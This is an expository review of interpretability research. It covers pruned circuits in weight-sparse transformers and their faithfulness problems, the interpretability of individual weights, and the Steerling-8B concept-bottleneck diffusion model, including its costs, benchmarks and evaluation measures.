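Gao and colleagues released the weights and pruned circuits of their sparse models, and anyone can browse the neurons of one model on Neuronpedia. Drori (2026) repeated the procedure in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, using four new two-layer models trained on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories. Three of the models are weight-sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, and one is dense.

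Drori used three tasks:

- After "when leo ran to the beach,", the model should predict "he".
- After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", it should predict "him". This is a simplified form of indirect object identification.
- At the end of a sentence, it should choose between a full stop and a question mark.

The main result mostly held. All the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't depend only on counting edges. However, the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is rough.

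The circuits also looked sensible, but Drori suspected that pruning had created some of what they seemed to show. One check was a nonsense task in which the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The stories give a model no reason to learn this, so a faithful method should find no small circuit for it. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and a loss below 0.05 nats, so it typically gave the "right" word a probability above 95 per cent. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, but that difference is too small to make a small circuit convincing in itself.

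Parts of the circuits also worked differently after pruning. In the intact model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. Pruning removes this head's queries and keys, so the head attends equally to every word. The pruned circuit still finds the pronoun because the remaining value nodes are almost zero except at names. An explanation based on this circuit would miss the step in which the intact model picks out the name.

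Pruning also changed what some individual nodes responded to. One node was positive on male names in the intact model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

The most informative test used new inputs. For the second task, Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the two people have different genders, such as Leo and Mia. A circuit can then get the right answer in two ways. It can output the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct method, or the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, which works only when the genders differ. The intact model was right on 89 per cent of these sentences and on 81 per cent of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it must mostly rely on the first name.

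Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. These circuits implemented the wrong rule, although the intact model followed the right one. The runs differed only in their seeds, so a researcher who pruned once could have reported either rule.

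### How a pruned circuit can cheat

Layer normalisation may explain part of this, because it divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose that 50 nodes each add 0.1 towards the correct answer, in a stream of size 10. After division, the answer has a strength of 5/10 = 0.5. If pruning keeps two of these nodes and the stream shrinks to 0.4, the strength is 0.2/0.4, which is also 0.5. The two nodes then seem to account for the answer's full strength, although they contributed only a twenty-fifth of it in the intact model.

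When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the intact model, circuits became much larger at the same loss. Their answers on same-gender names improved in one model but got worse in another, so fixing the divisor does not solve the problem by itself.

Drori blames the pruning rather than sparse training, because searching only for the smallest circuit with a low loss favors small explanations even when they are misleading. Drori had also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes. A commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

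It is therefore unclear how much the criticism affects the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation, larger models and code. Their bracket circuit has more support than most, because it correctly predicted mistakes of the intact model. The average circuit behind the factor of 16 has only the pruning result and the reverse ablation to support it. Gao and colleagues call mean ablation an imperfect test. In early experiments they tried a stricter one, replacing irrelevant nodes with values from other texts, and found it much harder to pass.

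They also explain why they did not use activation patching between paired prompts. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching would leave the name intact everywhere, so it would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. In their early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

Another commenter, who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components, had seen similar problems in that work. Someone who can freely choose what to remove from a large network can remove important parts whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result with very few nodes. For example, if one node adds 3 to the correct logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look irrelevant.

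The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose the ablations. The researcher decides which nodes belong to the circuit, and an optimiser then chooses which of the other nodes to remove, trying to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, it would remove only the node that adds 3, which would show that the node matters. The optimiser has to make one choice for a whole batch of texts, since otherwise it could exploit random noise in single texts and break even a faithful circuit. The commenter says this method makes it unnecessary to fix the divisor of the layer normalisation. The commenter's group had used adversarial ablation to train its decompositions, but the commenter reports no results on weight-sparse models.

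### Whether two models share a circuit

The conclusions also depend on choices other than pruning. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse versions of an eight-layer transformer to take the next step in short logical proofs. For example, given p and q, the model must produce the command that proves "p and q". They compared the circuits of the dense version with those of a version in which 75 per cent of the weights are zero.

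Sheng and Fu found little overlap between the circuits when they compared groups of connections, in some cases hardly more than chance would produce. The overlap was high when they compared each circuit's ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them to include. Such a rule can select the same heads in both models for reasons unrelated to what the heads do. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, the overlap fell sharply.

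Whether a sparse model has the same circuit as a dense one can depend on how a researcher breaks ties. Other findings were more robust. Circuits for proofs that combine two rules, such as "p and q, or r", contain nodes that the circuits for the single rules lack. Ablating these extra nodes in the sparse model reduced its accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs.

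### Describing single weights

Studying weights one at a time avoids the need to choose a task and prune the model to it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, examines which tokens a weight matters on, across all the text a model was made for. Doing this by hand would be nearly impossible, since even a small sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights.

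One method for explaining a weight sets it to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads the passages containing those tokens and writes a short Python function that is meant to return "true" wherever the weight matters. The language model makes 100 attempts, and only the best function counts.

To score a function f, the researchers compare four losses. L₀ is the loss of the intact model and L₁ the loss without the weight. L_f is the loss when the weight is present only where f is true, and L_not-f the loss when it is present only where f is false. Then

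recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not-f − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If keeping the weight only where f is true limits the rise to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where f is false limits the rise to 0.0008, the recovery for the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. The function f may be true for at most half of all tokens, because a function that was always true would give full recovery without explaining anything. A random function within this limit would score no more than about 0.5.

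The study covers MLP weights in four models: a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on broad text. Choosing the best of 100 attempts favours functions that happen to fit the passages at hand, so the researchers repeated the scoring on new text. In the strictest version, a weight's average score over ten new samples had to be reliably high:

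| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another version of the study, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These ranges match the middle column. The strictest test lowers all the figures but widens the gap between sparse and dense models.

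Part of this gap may arise because individual weights matter less in dense models. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one often changes the loss by too little to measure reliably, and no description of such a weight could pass. Weights with a large effect are rare in the dense models but more common in the sparse ones, where about a quarter of them pass the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also do better when weights with similar effects are compared, though the dense models had few weights with large effects to include. Drori's post lists a width of 128 for the dense model and at least 1,024 for the sparse ones, so the difference in width could also contribute.

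The exact percentages also depend on which language model writes the functions. Using a different language model changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true but uninformative, because at 99 per cent sparsity it would hold even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights. Most of the nonzero weights still have no robust description.

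The successful descriptions can reveal more than a neuron's activations do. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, the neuron for verbs of speech has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 strongest. Six respond to verbs such as "said" and "shouted". Three lower the neuron's activation on verbs of thought such as "believed", which keeps it from responding to similar words. Seven respond to commas and full stops, which helps to explain why the neuron is strongly negative on "is" and "are", because these words often follow punctuation in the stories.

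The method describes when a weight matters but not what it does, and a short function of nearby tokens can express only some conditions. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best score for this weight was −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string, and 0.83 when they could also use up to eight earlier tokens. Other weights may have equally clear roles that depend on the meaning of a sentence or on something much earlier in the text, and this test would classify them as uninterpretable.

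## Routing predictions through named concepts

In a sparse model, researchers still have to work out after training what each neuron or weight means. With a concept bottleneck, they choose the meanings first and train the model to use them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the method for classifiers in 2020. One function maps the input x to a list of concept scores c, and another predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

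x → c → y

A bird classifier might score "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", then predict the species from those scores. During training, a concept loss compares the scores with labels supplied in advance, because the scores could otherwise represent something other than the named concepts. A prediction loss compares the predicted species with the correct one, which encourages the model to produce scores that help identify the species.

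The classifier can't use anything missing from its list. If two species of gull have the same scores, it can't tell them apart. This is a much bigger problem for text, which no list of concepts fully describes. When Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues extended the method to generative models in 2024, they therefore added a channel u for information without a name:

x → (c, u) → y

Training also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed directions, so that the unnamed part, u, would not duplicate the named part, c. The penalty doesn't limit how much of the prediction passes through u.

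### A logit as a sum of concepts

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs, applies this idea to language. Madsen and colleagues placed the concept layer after the last transformer layer, just before the model computes its logits. The layer splits the final state h of the residual stream into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a sum over named concepts. Each has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction Kᵢ, so k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ. The vector û is a similar sum over unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Since the logit for a token y is the dot product of h with that token's vector W_y, it splits in the same way:

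logit = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Here is an invented example for the token "ball" after "The striker kicked the":

| Part | Activation | Dot product with "ball" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.70 |
| Children's games | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Banking | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Unnamed concepts | | | 1.10 |
| Remainder | | | 0.45 |
| Logit | | | 4.50 |

Setting the football activation to zero and holding everything else fixed would lower the logit to 1.80. A researcher can calculate this without running the model again.

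Madsen and colleagues define the remainder ε as h − k̂ − û, so the parts always add up to the original h, and the output weights receive the same vector as they would without the layer. This doesn't show that the concepts explain a prediction, because one could also split GPT-2's final state into 33,000 arbitrary vectors and a remainder that add up exactly. The concepts explain a prediction only if training keeps the remainder small and makes the activations match their names.

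### How training gives the concepts a role

Madsen and colleagues add three losses to the ordinary prediction loss. The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole passage of about 150 tokens, without showing which token expresses the concept. The layer therefore combines a concept's activations over the tokens it has to predict:

k_passage = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78, so one clear occurrence is enough to produce a high value. A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the correct named ones. An independence loss penalises linear correlation between k̂ and û.

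Training also drops parts of the remainder at random, which discourages the model from relying on it, and sometimes replaces the predicted k̂ with one computed from the true labels. In a test with 1.5 billion weights, the match between concepts and their names reached about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the probability of this replacement fell to one half and stayed there, but stalled near 2.6 when the probability fell to zero. The architecture and the concept loss were therefore not enough to keep the names accurate without this replacement.

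Another test removed the remainder, forcing every prediction through the named and unnamed concepts. The loss was well above the baseline throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a passage, levelled off around 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing gives 25 per cent. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder for this reason. Their later results on lost performance therefore apply to a concept layer that the model can partly bypass, and a strict bottleneck would reduce performance more.

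### Where the names come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Madsen and colleagues built one called Atlas. Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion weights, tagged 44 million passages with short phrases such as "fishing techniques". The researchers clustered the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 candidate concepts. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all of the 33,732 final labels describe topics, and a few describe tone or references to demographic groups. A smaller model then applied the labels to the 11 billion passages of training text.

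To check that the names made sense to people, the researchers showed nine annotators only the words most typical of a concept. In 55 per cent of responses they recognised a concept, and in 17 per cent they judged the words incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, names from the list scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fit the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of other, similar concepts.

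This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but the labels on individual passages are less reliable. On passages left out of its training data, the labelling model's labels averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. Mistral-Small also gave these ratings, so the same language model wrote the tags, named the concepts and rated the labels, and its weaknesses could affect every step.

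### The diffusion model underneath

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to predict the original tokens after a random share of a text has been masked, rather than to predict the next token. It works in blocks of 64 tokens, and each position can attend to every position in its own block and in all earlier blocks. To write text, the model starts with a block of masks, fills in the position it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is complete.

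Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several tokens, and partly because they wanted a trained way to represent missing information. To test whether "striker" influenced an answer, a researcher can replace it with the mask token, which appeared throughout the model's training. An ordinary language model has no such token, and setting the word's embedding to zero would give the model an input unlike its training data.

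In practice they use integrated gradients, with steps along a straight line from the mask's embedding to the word's. Training covers both ends of this line but not the mixtures in between, so the method only partly meets their own condition that training must prepare a model for the altered states used to explain it.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token transformers and diffusion models, each with and without the layer, using backbones of 10 million to 5 billion weights. For each compute budget, they estimated which model size gave the lowest loss, then fitted these losses with L = a · C^(−α), where L is the loss and C is the compute. They used a separate fit to estimate the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited model size and data.

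| Family | α | Fall in loss per doubling of compute | Estimated floor in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 4.1% | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 | 4.7% | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 3.6% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 4.9% | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the change as a small, fixed offset in the exponents and conclude that the penalty does not grow with scale. But a fixed offset in the exponents makes the difference in loss change with scale. According to these fits, models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. The researchers attribute the faster improvement to the fixed size of the concept list. The concept layer makes up about 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest model and 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, so the disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

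The estimated floors are also hard to take literally. Both models in a pair use the same text, and a concept layer cannot make that text about 0.7 nats more predictable. The fits show no growing penalty over the range tested, but they are too uncertain to predict the gap in a much larger model. That range is narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The budgets listed for the four families run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but it has no counterpart without the concept layer.

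Converting the offset into extra compute requires each family's factor a, which the table of fits leaves out. By the paper's formula for arithmetic per token, running the layer itself takes about 3 per cent of Steerling-8B's training compute. Making up for any increase in loss takes more. With exponents near 0.07, a model needs about 15 per cent more compute for each 1 per cent of extra loss, and about twice the compute for 5 per cent. Nothing in these results suggests an increase close to the 100 to 1,000 times more compute that weight-sparse models need.

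Madsen and colleagues also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. They predicted 2.61 nats and measured 2.72, which is fairly accurate for a model trained with about 250 times the compute of the largest test runs. Still, using the same conversion between loss and compute, the error of 0.11 nats is equivalent to about 1.8 times the compute, so predictions of this kind are too imprecise to rule out a moderate compute overhead.

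### Benchmark scores and the other causes of the gap

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The last column gives averages on a different set of six tests after training to follow instructions:

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
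|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11 per cent below the other models' average of 57.8, which fits the paper's claim of roughly 10 per cent. But it scores 23 per cent below the best of them, and the instruction-tuned version scores 26 per cent below its peers' average. Most of the peers' scores come from other reports, which may have used different test formats.

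The concept layer is only one possible cause of the gap. A smaller compute budget would lower any model's scores. Diffusion may also have an effect, but the losses of the four families can't be used to measure it. A diffusion model's loss is an estimate of an upper bound, and four ways of estimating it gave results up to a nat apart for the same model. LLaDA is the most useful comparison because it is a diffusion model of the same size without a concept layer. It scored 10 points higher, but it also used more compute and different training data.

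Some of the gap came from decisions unrelated to interpretability. Late in pretraining, the schedule masked up to 80 per cent of the text on average, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with less masking and a better mixture of text. MMLU accuracy rose from about 30 to 46 per cent, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14 to 44 per cent.

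The concept layer was present throughout, and this extra training made the model rely on it more. Data and masking can therefore change the scores by more than the difference between Steerling-8B and the average of its peers. Isolating the layer's effect would require training the same 8-billion-weight diffusion model on the same text without the layer.

### Measures that improve with scale

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer in four ways. All four measures improved with compute in the smaller models, both next-token and diffusion. The predictions below for Steerling-8B use compute alone:

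| Measure | Better when | Predicted | Measured | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of the logit from concepts | Higher | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

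Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected concepts better and kept named and unnamed concepts further apart, possibly because a longer vector has more room for both. More training text mainly improved the match between concepts and their names. Compute alone explained 49 to 75 per cent of the variation between models, depending on the measure, while size and data together explained 62 to 94 per cent.

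Guide Labs also reports that the overlap in Steerling-8B was better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from compute alone. But the measured overlap was about two and a half times the 0.62 predicted from size and data, and that prediction method had fitted the smaller models better. The overlap nearly doubled after instruction tuning.

The concepts' share of the logit includes both named and unnamed concepts. In the "ball" example, the share is (2.95 + 1.10) / 4.50 = 0.90. It would still be 0.90 if the named concepts contributed only 0.05 and the unnamed ones 4.00. Steerling-8B's share of 0.88 therefore does not show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts, especially since the model has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones.

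The detection error of 0.002 is not, on its own, evidence that the layer recognises concepts. Nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage, so almost any detector would have a small error. The labelling model assigned about eight of the 33,732 labels to each passage in its test. At that rate, a detector that gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732, whatever the text, would also have an error of about 0.002.

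The match with names is better evidence, because no loss during pretraining directly rewarded a concept for promoting words related to its name. Later training did reward this, though the score hardly changed. Mistral-Small was again the judge. Training the same model with the concept labels shuffled between passages would be a useful control, similar to the randomised networks researchers have used to check SAEs. The four measures can only compare models that have a concept layer, so they cannot show that Steerling-8B is easier to understand than an ordinary model. Guide Labs has released the base and instruction-tuned models, so outside researchers can run their own tests.

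### Whether the named concepts cause the output

A concept's contribution to a logit can be measured correctly but still mislead readers about what influenced the prediction. For example, if the activation for "sports" also carries information about a person's gender, a reader who sees only the name "sports" will misunderstand the contribution. Researchers call this concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues name it as a risk, and they replaced predicted concepts with true labels during training partly to limit it. They phased out this replacement after pretraining so that the model would learn to use its own predictions. The loss on predicting text could then push extra information into the activations again.

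Steering provides a more direct test. If the model uses a concept's direction, adding that direction to its internal state should make it write about the concept. The researchers tried this with 72 concepts, and Mistral-Small rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. Before any training on steering, the results were:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
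|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Direction added | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

The directions clearly influence what the model writes, but they also make the text worse. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer at any strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model was never trained with added directions.

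Training the model to respond to added directions then raised the harmonic mean to 1.15. This training makes the model easier to control, but the higher score is weaker evidence about ordinary predictions, because a model can learn to respond to an added direction without relying on that direction when nothing is added.

The concept layer also explains only the last step. It can show that "football" raised the logit for "ball", but not how the 32 transformer layers below detected that the text was about football. Those layers remain dense, and their neurons may be as polysemantic as in any other model. The definition of "interpretable by design" in the survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues requires readable parts on the path to the output. The concept layer meets this definition, but the layers below it do not. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to answer specified questions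 about an output, not to explain every neuron or attention head.

The list of concepts may also be unsuitable for the questions that circuit researchers usually ask. In the string-closing task, for example, a label such as "Python programming" applies equally to both quotation marks, so the information that decides between them would probably be in the unnamed concepts or the remainder. A concept layer is more useful for questions about subject matter, such as whether medical or legal ideas influenced an answer.

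### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can be fully expressive and interpretable at once, which is a stronger claim than that the offset is small. On their view, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. They report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones. Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their manuscript, so the two projects are not entirely separate.

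Barbiero and colleagues require that a model's concepts mean the same to the model and its user, that fixing the concepts fixes the output, and that the concepts combine in a way the user can follow. They define shared meaning by the direction of change. If someone enlarges an apple in a picture, the model's score for "size" must rise, but the amount does not matter. One could test Steerling-8B similarly by rewriting a passage to be more about football and checking whether the football activation rises. This would expose misnamed concepts, though not necessarily leakage, since a "sports" activation that also encodes gender could still rise when a passage becomes more about sports.

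Steerling-8B does not meet the second requirement if only named concepts count, because the unnamed concepts and the remainder can change the output while the named ones stay fixed. To address the third requirement, Madsen and colleagues eventually limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. Adding 160 terms is simple arithmetic, but that is still a lot for a person to take in.

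Expressiveness concerns only which functions a model could compute with the right weights, so a fully expressive interpretable model could still need several times as much compute as an ordinary model to learn the same functions. When Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder, performance fell even though the model had about 135,000 concepts available. Barbiero and colleagues could reply that another design would avoid this loss. They would need comparisons at equal compute and several model sizes to support this, using models that meet all three requirements.
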